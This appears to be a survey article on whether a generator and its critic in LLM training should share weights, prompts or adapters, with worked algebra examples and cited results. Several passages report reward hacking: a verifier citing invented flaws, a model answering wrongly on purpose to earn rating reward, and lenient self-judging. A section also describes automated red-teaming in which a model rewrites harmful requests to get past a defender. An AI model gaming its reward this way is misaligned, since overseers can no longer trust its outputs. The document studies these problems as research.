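# Separate networks, shared weights or role prompts for a generator and its critic

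## The two roles and four ways to build them

In a generator–critic scheme, one role, the generator, produces text such as an answer, a proof or a program, and a second role, the critic, judges that output or looks for faults in it. Developers of large language models use such pairs both during and after training. During training, the critic's judgment can serve as the reward that shapes the generator. After training, the critic can pick the best of many answers or send a bad one back for revision. A critic that returns a verdict or score of correctness is called a verifier. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes dozens of verifiers, some of which output only a number while others write a critique first, and classifies them mainly by training method. Apart from the training method, developers also make quite different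 choices about how much of the network the two roles should share.

The question goes back at least to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on school mathematics, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution by its final answer. They then trained a second model on the marked solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, this verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. They kept the two networks separate to prevent the generator from overfitting, but thought they could in principle combine them. Shen and colleagues, working at the same time, trained a single model to both generate and rank solutions.

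### What makes the roles opposed

The verifier in that experiment chose among the generator's answers but never changed the generator. Opposition begins when the critic's success costs the generator reward. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training models to write biographies and code, the critic reads an output and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false claim or a test case that the program will fail. An outside validator then settles the matter, by checking the claim against Wikipedia or by running the test. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. With $s$ for the prompt, $a$ for the output, $c$ for the requirement that the critic picks out, and $R(s,a,c) = 1$ when the output meets that requirement, the objective is

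$$\max_{\pi^g}\ \min_{\pi^c}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

where $\pi^g$ is the generator and $\pi^c$ the critic. The generator has to hold up against the most damaging complaint that the critic can find.

Without the validator, a critic rewarded for finding faults could get that reward by inventing them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered a version of this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their proof verifier could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that did not exist, so they trained another model to check the cited flaws. The validator may also share a backbone model with the generator and critic. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) does this with a frozen validator, adapting RLAC to questions about social situations, where there is no Wikipedia article or test to consult.

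Take a small example. The task is to solve 3 − 2(x − 4) = 5. The generator expands the bracket correctly and gets 11 − 2x = 5. It then subtracts 11 from both sides and writes −2x = 6, where it should have −2x = −6. A minus sign has gone missing, and the answer comes out as x = −3 instead of x = 3. If the critic points to the subtraction and the validator confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If the critic accepts the solution, the generator earns 1 for a wrong answer. (A complaint about the expansion, which is fine, would have the same effect on the rewards.)

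A shared failure occurs when the generator is wrong and the critic accepts its answer. When the system is only answering questions, a shared failure lets one wrong answer through. In training it does more harm, because the reward makes the generator more likely to repeat the error. The critic can also reject a correct answer, which causes other problems but is not a shared failure.

### How training changes the weights

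A rollout is one complete output sampled from a model: the whole solution to the equation, say, or the whole critique of it. A policy gradient is a rule for changing a model's weights according to the reward that its rollouts earned. The usual set-up, as in *RL Tango* (2025), a method that trains a generator and a verifier in turns, treats the prompt plus the text so far as the current state and the next token as the action. In its simplest form the gradient is

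$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\,[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout and $A(y)$ the advantage, meaning how much better the rollout did than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout's tokens and a negative one lowers it. GRPO, a variant that many of these methods use, takes its baseline from a group of rollouts on the same prompt: it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight are right and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

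When the only reward is a final verdict, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training penalizes the correct expansion in the example along with the dropped sign. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) describes the same problem in code, where one bad line can get a whole program penalized. This is one reason to use a critic that can locate the error.

The trunk of a network is its main body, which turns text into internal vectors. A head is a small output layer on top. A language model already has one head, which turns the vectors into probabilities for the next token, and a developer can add another that turns them into a score. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a verifier head that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The developers trained it on the generator's own answers, 16 per training question, labeled right or wrong.

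A LoRA adapter gives a role its own small set of trainable weights inside the trunk. *LoRA* (2021) freezes the pretrained weights and adds small trainable matrices to the layers. Where the base network multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted network computes $Wx + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose product has a low rank $r$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r = 32$, the adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so a new adapter doesn't change the network's output. Two roles with new adapters therefore start as the same model and differ only in their prompts. Switching roles later means swapping one adapter's matrices for the other's, which *OLoRA* (2024) lists as an advantage for tasks in general.

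### The four arrangements

*Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) writes θ for the generator's weights and φ for the verifier's. The generator and verifier can share all, some or none of their weights, though the notation suggests two separate objects.

| Arrangement | Current weights | Starting weights | Pretraining data | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, two role prompts | All in common | Same | Same | Same, if anyone trains the model |
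| One trunk, separate heads or adapters | Trunk in common | Same trunk | Same | Usually the same |
| Separate copies of one base | None in common | Same | Same | Joint or separate |
| Different families | None in common | Different | Overlapping to an unknown degree | Joint or separate |

With two role prompts, a single network plays both roles, so θ = φ throughout. The model solves the equation under one prompt and looks for the mistake in the solution under the other. In the untrained version, no weights change. In the trained version, if the critique catches the missing sign, the update raises the probability of the critique and lowers that of the solution, and both effects come from changing the same weights. RARO, the method in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), trains one network this way, with rollouts from both roles in one batch.

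When the two roles share a trunk, what an update changes depends on whether the developer has frozen the trunk. Cao and He freeze it. Their coder and critic are two LoRA adapters on one base model, and each training step updates the critic's adapter, then the coder's. In the algebra example, the reward for catching the sign error would change only the critic's adapter, and the penalty for making it would change only the generator's. Whatever the trunk encodes about negative numbers would stay the same for both. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same layout for a different pair of roles. If the trunk stays trainable and only the heads are separate, training either role changes the trunk, and this setup behaves much more like the one with two prompts. A critic that is only a scoring head can give the solution a low score but cannot point to the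 subtraction.

Separate copies start from the same weights but are trained independently. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to plant errors in solutions and another to find them. RLAC also starts its generator and critic from one backbone. The critic's reward for catching the missing sign now updates only φ, and the generator's penalty updates only θ. But if the base model tended to lose minus signs, both copies start with that tendency, and only training can remove it. Readers can easily mistake copies for a common trunk when a description stresses how similar the two networks are. The critic in *DART* (2026) has the generator's architecture except for the final head, but the two are separate networks and don't share weights.

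In the fourth arrangement, the generator and critic come from different model families. A Llama model might check a Qwen model's algebra, for example. As with copies, the updates go to separate networks, and often nobody updates the critic at all. Unlike copies, the two models have no common starting weights, so a shared habit of losing signs would have to arise in each one independently or come from text that both developers used. Outsiders can seldom tell how much text the developers have in common. The developer's name is also an unreliable guide to a model's family. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the researchers train Qwen2.5-7B and check its answers partly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on outputs from its own R1.

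Real systems do not always fit one row of the table. RL Tango pairs Qwen2.5-Math-7B as generator with Qwen2.5-7B as verifier, which is one family but two sets of starting weights. Chen and colleagues trained their critic against a copy of its own base and afterwards used it to guide solvers that included a Llama model. DeepSeekMath-V2 is even harder to place. In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and started the generator from the verifier's checkpoint. From the second round on, they started the verifier from a checkpoint that combined both skills. One final model did both jobs. They also report that before they trained the generator to assess itself, it tended to call its own proofs correct where the dedicated verifier easily found flaws. The generator had to write and judge the proof in one response, so the shared context may explain this leniency as well as the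 weights do, and the result is not clear evidence against using a single model.

### Evidence from neighbouring role pairs

Few experiments keep an opposed generator and critic fixed and vary only how the two are built. Much of the direct evidence comes from other pairs of roles and applies only partly to this one.

In proposer–solver training, one role writes tasks and the other solves them. Designers commonly reward the proposer for tasks near the limit of the solver's ability. An impossible equation earns the proposer nothing, so the two roles are only partly at odds. The larger difference from a generator and critic is that the proposer acts before there is an answer to judge, so it cannot share in the solver's failure by accepting a wrong solution. An experiment with such a pair can show whether one set of weights can do both jobs, but not whether a critic would notice the missing sign.

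The rewards in attacker–defender pairs are closer to those of a generator and its critic. The attacker writes a harmful request, the defender must respond safely, and in the version that La Malfa and colleagues analyse, a reward model gives the defender some score r and the attacker −r. But here too, the first role writes the input and a third party judges. The two roles' skills also differ more than they do in algebra. An attacker has to elicit exactly the behaviour that the defender is learning to avoid, whereas spotting a lost minus sign and keeping it in place require much the same knowledge. Attackers and defenders may therefore interfere with each other more than generators and critics do.

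In SPC, a "sneaky generator" competes against a critic, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The generator turns a correct step into a wrong one rather than trying to solve the problem. The error types listed in its instructions include invalid algebraic operations, which would cover a dropped sign. Chen and colleagues count a corrupted step as valid only if a solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the corrupted one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest with separate weights for the two players. Such games produce training data for critics. In SPC, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with human marks for each step, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. But planted errors may differ from the errors a model makes while trying to be right, which are the ones that matter for shared failure.

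Other pairs cooperate. The verifier in RL Tango earns its reward when its verdict matches the known correctness of the answer, so it earns as much for passing x = 3 as for rejecting x = −3. The generator receives a reward for its final answer and smaller ones for each step that the verifier approves; in a three-step solution, the faulty subtraction would bring −1/3. Cao and He likewise train their critic to predict whether a program will pass its tests. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the critic earns reward only if the generator follows its feedback and the revision improves. None of these critics gains from the generator's failure, so good results with shared weights in a cooperating pair don't show how opposed rewards would affect those weights. Findings about which errors a critic overlooks should transfer better, although a critic rewarded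 for accuracy may balance missed errors against false alarms differently from one rewarded for finding faults.

Disputes over the four arrangements concern four points. The first is interference, where training one role harms the other's performance because they share weights. The second is whether a critic that shares the generator's weights, or started from the same weights, misses the generator's errors. The third is whether joint training may make a critic that began as a separate model less independent. The fourth is cost.

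## The case for one model with two prompts

The case for a single model starts from the idea that producing answers and judging them take much the same skill. A critic that learns to notice a missing minus sign in a finished solution has probably learned something about signs, and a generator with the same weights can use that knowledge when it moves a term across an equation. Training the generator could also improve the critic because, as Cai and colleagues point out, checking an answer to a hard maths problem often means solving the problem from scratch. On this view, separate networks waste data because each learns only from its own role's rollouts.

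*Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) introduces $\text{RL}^V$, which applies the idea to a cooperative pair. Reinforcement learning on maths produces many solutions that the reward has already marked right or wrong. $\text{RL}^V$ reuses these solutions to train the same model to predict whether a solution to a given problem is correct. At test time the model writes several solutions and scores each one. Because the generator and verifier cooperate, $\text{RL}^V$ is better evidence for combining the two skills in one model than for combining two opposed rewards.

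Opposed roles also have to stay fairly evenly matched. If the critic rejects or accepts everything the generator writes, every rollout earns the same reward (0 or 1, respectively) and GRPO gets no training signal. When one network plays both roles, anything that makes the generator more capable is immediately available to the critic.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for games. It trains one model to play both sides of TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, with a system prompt that tells the model which player it is. The opponent therefore improves as the model does. At three points in training, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. A fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was much less useful. A model trained against it won none of its games at step 16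 and 62.5% at step 384, when the researchers think it was exploiting the opponent's fixed habits.

The self-play also improved reasoning outside the games. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, compared with 39.7% when the same model was fine-tuned on 25,000 games played by a stronger one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only two points. None of these runs used two separate networks, which would also keep pace with each other as long as both kept training. The results therefore favour an opponent that keeps training over a fixed one, but they don't show that the opponent has to share the model's weights.

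SPAG (2024), by Cheng, Hu and colleagues, is an early example of the same approach. One language model played both sides of Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which the attacker tries to get the defender to say a secret word without realising it, and the defender tries to guess the word. Liu and colleagues note in the SPIRAL paper that SPAG used a single game and offline updates. The model learned from games it had already played, so the opponent in its training data was always somewhat out of date.

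Using one model also saves memory, because developers have to hold only one set of trainable weights. For a group with a few GPUs, this may determine whether it can train a critic at all.

### Looking for one's own weak points

A more ambitious argument is that a model is well placed to find its own weaknesses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, which presents Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model as both attacker and defender. They avoided a second model partly because it would double the memory requirement or force them to keep moving parameters on and off the GPUs, which would put the method out of reach of some researchers. They also wanted both players to start from the same state, so that the model would find and correct its own blind spots and not overfit to the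 habits of an outside attacker.

Each round starts from a harmful or harmless seed request. The model rewrites the request under the attacker's prompt, then answers the rewritten version under the defender's prompt. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes and passes only the final text to the other role. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

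The defender gains when its response is harmless and loses when it is harmful, and the attacker gets the opposite. If this were the only reward, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore also reward it for answering harmless requests, and the attacker can win by getting it to refuse one. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the seed's intent, so that it can't turn every harmless request into a harmful one. Rollouts from both roles go into the same training batches and update the same weights.

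Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose that an unsafe response scores −1 and a plain refusal scores 0. If the defender gave an unsafe response to some request, the attacker could send that request every time and hold the score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two would not be at equilibrium. A defender at equilibrium therefore responds safely to every request, at least as scored by the reward model.

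The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also has no bearing on whether the players should share weights, because the proof treats attacker and defender as two independent policies. If anything, sharing makes the equilibrium harder to reach, since one network with two prompts may not be able to represent every pair of policies that two networks could.

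The models that Liu and colleagues trained did well compared with their starting versions. There were five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and four had already had ordinary safety training. On the hardest set of harmful requests for Qwen2.5-14B, its rate of harmful responses fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. It still answered 96.9% of harmless requests worded to look harmful, down from 99.2%.

The attacker also became more varied. Its output was 17.8% more diverse, by a measure of similarity in meaning, than that of an attacker Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o also sorted about 250 requests from each attacker into 35 published tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its requests, whereas the self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 29.8%. Liu and colleagues summarize each distribution as an effective number of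 tactics, $2^H$, where $H$ is its entropy in bits. A model that used four tactics equally often would have $H = 2$ and an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the other.

It makes sense that training the defender as well would have this effect. Once the defender learns to handle a tactic, the attacker has to look for another, whereas against a fixed defender it can keep using the first tactic that worked. But this explanation would apply equally to two separate models that train together. Liu and colleagues compare self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender and training a defender against fixed attacks, but not with training two networks together. La Malfa and colleagues have since compared the method with a version that uses separate adapters.

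Self-play's advantage over ordinary defender training also varies by model. Liu and colleagues' recommended version mixes in some general conversation data to keep the model from becoming a worse assistant. When both methods used this data, self-play did better than training on fixed attacks on seven of nine measures of how Qwen2.5-14B handled harmful requests. It did better on three measures for Qwen2.5-7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B, with one tie each. Without the conversation data, self-play did better on all nine measures for the 7B model and eight for Llama, but the self-play Llama answered only 85% of the harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 95% for the Llama trained on fixed attacks.

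One visible side effect of sharing was that the attacker sometimes refused to do its job. In that role, Llama 3.1 8B refused in 25.3% of the samples that Liu and colleagues checked, while the three Qwen models refused in about 0.1% or fewer. Liu and colleagues think Llama's strong tendency to refuse carried over to the attacker through the shared weights. This is plausible because the defender earns rewards for refusing harmful requests, and the attacker's instructions resemble one. But a separate attacker that started from the same Llama model would probably refuse sometimes too, and they didn't train one to compare. When they started from a Llama variant with its refusals largely removed, the rate was 7.2%.

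The argument about weak points applies better to a generator and critic when something outside the model judges the outcome. The attacker in Self-RedTeam doesn't need to know where the model is weak, because it can try many attacks and an outside classifier will reward the ones that work. RLAC's validator is a similar safeguard. But if a model has to judge its own algebra with no outside check, and it tends to overlook missing minus signs, it will write a wrong solution as generator and accept it as critic, and the reward won't reflect the mistake.

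### RARO: one model against an expert's answers

RARO avoids that problem by showing the critic an expert's answer. The critic has to tell it from the model's answer, and the generator tries to make this impossible. Cai and colleagues designed RARO for tasks such as writing, where good examples are plentiful but no program can check a new answer. They also tested it on maths, where they could measure accuracy. Their main maths dataset, DeepMath, has about 103,000 problems, and its expert answers are just the correct final answers.

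One training step goes as follows.

1. The model, in the generator role, reasons about a question and gives an answer. It does this 16 times for each question.
2. The program pairs each answer with the expert's answer to the same question.
3. The same model, now in the critic role, reads the question and both answers, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
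4. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the generator's. The generator earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. (These are the values for DeepMath.)
5. The pairs go into a store, and the critic then practises on a mixture: half of its pairs come from the current batch and half from the store of old ones.
6. The program puts the rollouts of both roles into one batch and updates the shared weights.

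In the algebra example from earlier, the expert's answer is x = 3 and the generator's is x = −3. The critic can check both in 3 − 2(x − 4) = 5. The left side is 5 when x = 3 and 17 when x = −3, so a careful critic picks the expert's answer and earns 1, while the generator earns nothing. If the generator also answers x = 3, a tie is the sensible verdict.

The critic can also call a tie when it is uncertain. If it assigns probability $p$ to its preferred answer being the expert's, picking that answer has an expected reward of $p$, while a tie has a fixed reward of 0.55. A critic that maximises its reward should therefore call a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. For the generator, suppose that four answers to a question get the verdicts expert, expert, tie and generator. Their rewards are 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.4. Cai and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation,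 so the advantages are −0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Training therefore most strongly reinforces the answer that the critic mistook for the expert's, even if that answer was wrong.

The update in the last step maximises

$$m_g\,J_g(\theta) + m_c\,J_c(\theta) - \beta\,K(\theta)$$

where $J_g$ and $J_c$ are the objectives of the generator and the critic, and $K$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the model that training started from. The multipliers $m_g$ and $m_c$ let the developers strengthen one role relative to the other, which Cai and colleagues count as a further convenience of sharing. For DeepMath they used 1/9 for the generator and 8/9 for the critic.

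The store of old answers keeps the critic from forgetting. Without it, the generator could return to a trick that the critic had once learned to detect but no longer trained on. Cai and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the store. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic ended up calling everything a tie. Older adversarial methods with two separate networks have the same problem, so it isn't specific to shared weights.

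Cai and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing one part at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and measuring accuracy on 635 held-out DeepMath problems.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method, one shared model | 41.3 ± 1.9 |
| Two separate models | 39.4 ± 1.9 |
| No ties allowed | 38.6 ± 1.9 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 ± 1.9 |
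| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9 ± 1.9 |
| No store of old answers | 35.4 ± 1.8 |

This is a rare direct comparison between one model and two in an opposed game, and the shared model scores higher. But the gap is only 1.9 points, about one standard error, or some 12 problems out of 635. The result also comes from a single model size and a single dataset. The error figures come from resampling the test problems, so they don't include variation between training runs. Cai and colleagues describe every drop in the table as significant, which is too strong for this one. The two-model version may also have differed in more than its weights, since sharing weights allowed them to replace alternating updates with a single mixed batch.

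Sharing seems to have done no harm here and may have helped a little. That could be enough reason for a developer who is short of memory to use one model. But sharing mattered less than any other part of the method. Even with two models, RARO scored slightly higher than the 37.7% reached by the best rival method that also worked without a verifier.

The trained model was also a useful judge of its own work. Cai and colleagues had it write 16 answers to each problem and then compare them in pairs, in a knockout tournament with four votes per match. Compared with a single answer, the tournament raised accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 57.8% to 68.4% at 7 billion. So the two roles can share weights without either becoming useless. Cai and colleagues did not test a separately trained critic in the tournament, so we don't know whether one would have chosen better.

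The critic also shows some signs of leniency. After about 150 steps, it declared a tie in around 70% of cases. The finished model got only 41% of the test problems right, so many of those ties probably went to wrong answers, although the two figures come from different sets of problems. A tie also gives the two roles a combined reward of 1.15, compared with 1 for a clear verdict. Each role's update uses only its own reward, so the model has no direct incentive to arrange ties with itself, and any unsure critic would declare many ties. It would still be useful to know how often the critic in the two-model version declared them.

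The game was less stable for poetry than for maths. With the 7-billion-parameter model, both roles' rewards and the quality of the poems fluctuated during training, though the overall trend was upwards. Cai and colleagues compare this with the instability of adversarial training in image generation, and don't attribute it to the shared weights.

### Repairs that sharing needs

Using one network for two opposed jobs requires care with the rewards. The simplest problem is that one role may be easier than the other. In TicTacToe, the player who moves first has an advantage. Suppose the first player averages +0.3, where a win is +1 and a loss is −1. The second player then averages −0.3, and the average over both roles is 0. If training uses this shared average as its baseline, the model's moves as first player will tend to look better than average and its moves as second player worse, regardless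 of their quality.

SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average for each role in each game. After a game with result $R_p$ for role $p$, the program updates the baseline $b_p$ and computes the advantage $A_p$:

$$b_p \leftarrow \alpha b_p + (1-\alpha)R_p, \qquad A_p = R_p - b_p$$

where $\alpha$ sets how slowly the baseline changes. With the averages above, a win as first player counts for about 0.7 and a win as second player for about 1.3. A loss counts for −1.3 as first player and −0.7 as second. The model thus gets more credit for doing well in the harder seat.

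Liu and colleagues found that SPIRAL needed separate baselines. When they trained with ordinary policy gradients and without them, the model gradually stopped reasoning before it moved. Its reasoning text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With separate baselines, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the score rose from 40% to 47%. They blame the collapse on noisy gradients. This explanation fits the mathematics, because a baseline of this kind reduces random variation in the update without changing its average direction.

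Liu and colleagues use a similar fix in Self-RedTeam. They standardise the attacker's and defender's advantages separately, and say this was critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards. A generator–critic pair would have the same problem whenever one role wins most of the time. A critic that catches nine wrong answers out of ten would have a high average reward that has little to do with any particular critique. Standardising each role separately gives the shared model the separate baselines that two networks would normally have by default.

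A worse problem can arise when the model writes its answer and its judgment in one rollout and receives one combined reward. ADPO (Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization) trains one model to answer a question and then rate its own answer. Its developers found that if they simply added the reward for a correct answer to the reward for an accurate rating, the model learned to answer wrongly and give itself a low rating. It still earned the reward for an accurate rating, and a deliberately wrong answer is much easier to rate accurately than a real attempt.

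For example, suppose a model tries a hard problem four times and gets it wrong every time. Twice it rates its answer low, which is accurate, and twice it rates it high. If a correct answer and an accurate rating each earn 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and applies each one to its whole rollout. Training therefore makes the wrong answers in the first two rollouts more likely, along with the accurate ratings.

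To fix this, ADPO computes two advantages for each rollout, one for the answer and one for the rating, and uses token masks to apply each one only to its own part of the text. In the example, all four answers earn 0, so their advantages are 0 and the answer tokens don't contribute to the update. The accurate ratings still get +1 and the inaccurate ones −1. RARO doesn't need the masks because it generates the answer and the verdict as separate rollouts, each with its own reward.

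Separate baselines and token masks ensure that each piece of text is credited correctly. But all the updates go into the same weights, so the two roles' gradients can still conflict.

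## The case for a shared trunk with separate heads or adapters

One way around this conflict is for the generator and critic to share most of the network, called the trunk, and for each to have a small head or adapter of its own. Supporters of this design agree with supporters of a single model that both roles need the same understanding of the problem, which the trunk can supply. They keep the heads or adapters separate because the generator uses that understanding to write the next line, while the critic uses it to judge the lines already written.

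### Which weights each role can move

Three designs fit this description, and they protect the roles from each other to very different degrees.

| Design | The generator's training changes | The critic's training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads on a trunk that both roles train | The trunk and the generator's head | The trunk and the critic's head |
| A critic's head on a frozen trunk | Nothing | The critic's head |
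| One adapter per role on a frozen trunk | The generator's adapter | The critic's adapter |

When both roles train the trunk, its weights $W$ move along $\nabla_W J_g + \lambda \nabla_W J_c$, where $J_g$ and $J_c$ are the generator's and critic's objectives and $\lambda$ is the weight on the critic's gradient. If the two roles have opposed rewards, their gradients can conflict, as they can with two role prompts.

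With a frozen trunk, training the critic cannot damage the generator, but the critic's head can only use information that the trunk's vectors already contain. The head can learn to tell which of −2x = 6 and −2x = −6 is wrong only if their vectors differ in some way that correlates with being wrong. The generator also has to stay fixed, because further training that changed the trunk would give the head vectors unlike the ones it was trained on.

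Adapters relax both limits because they sit inside the layers. The critic's adapter can change how the network processes the equation, and the generator can keep training through its own adapter.

### Early evidence from Go and from word prediction

Some of the evidence for a shared trunk predates today's language models. DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, had won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that defeated a human champion. Earlier versions used one network to propose moves (the policy) and another to predict the winner (the value), while AlphaGo Zero used a single network with two outputs.

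To test how much this mattered, DeepMind's researchers trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. Two had a common trunk for policy and value, and two had separate policy and value networks. Within each pair, one used a plain convolutional design and the other a residual design, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. They then combined each of the four with AlphaGo Zero's search and had the resulting players compete at five seconds a move.

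Combining policy and value in one network made it slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners, and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points. A player with that lead should score about 97% against its opponent. Switching to a residual design added about as much. Some of the gain from sharing may have come from speed, since a combined network evaluates a position in one pass instead of two, which lets the player search more positions in five seconds.

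The value output resembles a critic that scores an unfinished solution, but it has no quarrel with the policy. Slides for a course at Rose-Hulman (2024) summarise the training targets: the move probabilities should match those that the search arrives at, and the predicted winner should match the actual winner. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

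where $v$ is the predicted result, $z$ the actual one, $p_a$ the network's probability for move $a$ and $\pi_a$ the search's probability. Neither term shrinks when the other output gets worse. The experiment therefore shows that two cooperating roles can gain a great deal from a common trunk, and it leaves open what would happen to two opposed ones.

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) trained a pair that looks more like a generator and critic. The generator sees a sentence with 15% of its tokens masked and fills them in. The discriminator reads the result and marks each token as original or replaced. Given "subtract 11 from both sides" with the first word masked, the generator might write "add", and the discriminator should mark "add" as replaced. After training, the developers discard the generator and keep the discriminator for other language tasks.

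Clark and colleagues compared three degrees of weight sharing between a generator and discriminator of equal size. They measured each by its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

| Weights in common | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 83.6 |
| Token embeddings only | 84.3 |
| All weights of the two encoders | 84.4 |

Token embeddings are the vectors, one per token, that the trunk takes as input. Sharing them brought nearly all of the benefit. Clark and colleagues think this is because the generator's output layer adjusts the vector of every token at each step, whereas the discriminator adjusts only those of tokens that appear in its text. Sharing the rest of the network added 0.1 points, too little to count as evidence either way because each score comes from a single pretraining run. It also forced the two networks to be the same size, although the discriminator did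 best with a generator a quarter to half its size, so their later experiments shared only the embeddings. This is weak support for a common trunk, though it is somewhat reassuring that sharing one did no harm.

Like the two outputs of AlphaGo Zero, ELECTRA's generator and discriminator are not truly opposed. The generator learns to restore the original word and is not rewarded for fooling the discriminator. If it restores the right word, the discriminator's correct answer is "original". Clark and colleagues also tried an adversarial version, which used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for fooling the discriminator, but it produced a less useful discriminator. The adversarial generator restored 58% of masked words, compared with 65% for the ordinary one, and put most of its probability on a single word, so its replacements had little variety. The researchers blame the difficulty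 of reinforcement learning over a large vocabulary, which would affect separate networks too.

The two jobs conflicted even without opposed rewards. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) points out that filling in words favours similar vectors for similar words, because either word might fit, while detecting replacements favours vectors that are easy to tell apart. In a shared embedding table, the two losses pull the same vectors in different directions. The paper reports that the average similarity between pairs of token vectors was 0.45 in a generator with its own table and 0.02 in a discriminator with its own. In the shared table it was also 0.02, so the vectors were as spread out as those trained by the discriminator alone. This may partly reflect the loss weights, since the discriminator's loss counted 50 times as much.

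Their remedy was to let only the generator change the common table. The discriminator uses

$$E_D = \mathrm{sg}(E_G) + E_\Delta$$

where $E_G$ is the generator's table, $E_\Delta$ is a correction that belongs to the discriminator, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that the discriminator's loss does not reach $E_G$. The correction starts at zero, as a LoRA adapter does, and the discriminator's training changes nothing else in its table.

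| Token embeddings | Sentence inference (MNLI), accuracy | Question answering (SQuAD 2.0), F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common, changed by both roles | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| Separate | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| Common, with a private correction | 89.3 | 87.2 |

The ordering is consistent with the case for adapters. Separate tables avoided the conflict and made the generator's training converge faster, but the discriminator lost the benefit of the generator's vectors. The private correction kept that benefit and avoided the conflict. However, the gaps are small, each design has only one score, and the experiment concerns only the embedding table. The correction is also as large as the table, and the generator's training keeps updating the table, so the design only loosely resembles small adapters on a frozen trunk.

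### A verifier on the generator's frozen trunk

If a generator and its critic need the same understanding, the generator's internal vectors should contain information about its own errors, even where its output doesn't reveal them. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4×4 Sudoku with a masked diffusion model, a language model that starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps, with the whole sequence as input at each step. For every cell the model had filled, the paper compared two ways of telling whether the digit was wrong: the probability the model had given that digit, and a probe, which is a linear classifier applied to the model's internal vectors.

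The comparison uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong cell gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.838 and the model's own probabilities 0.685. At the step when the model first chose the digit, the probe scored 0.866 and the probabilities 0.732. The trunk therefore contained a good deal of information about errors that was not easy to get from the generator's own output.

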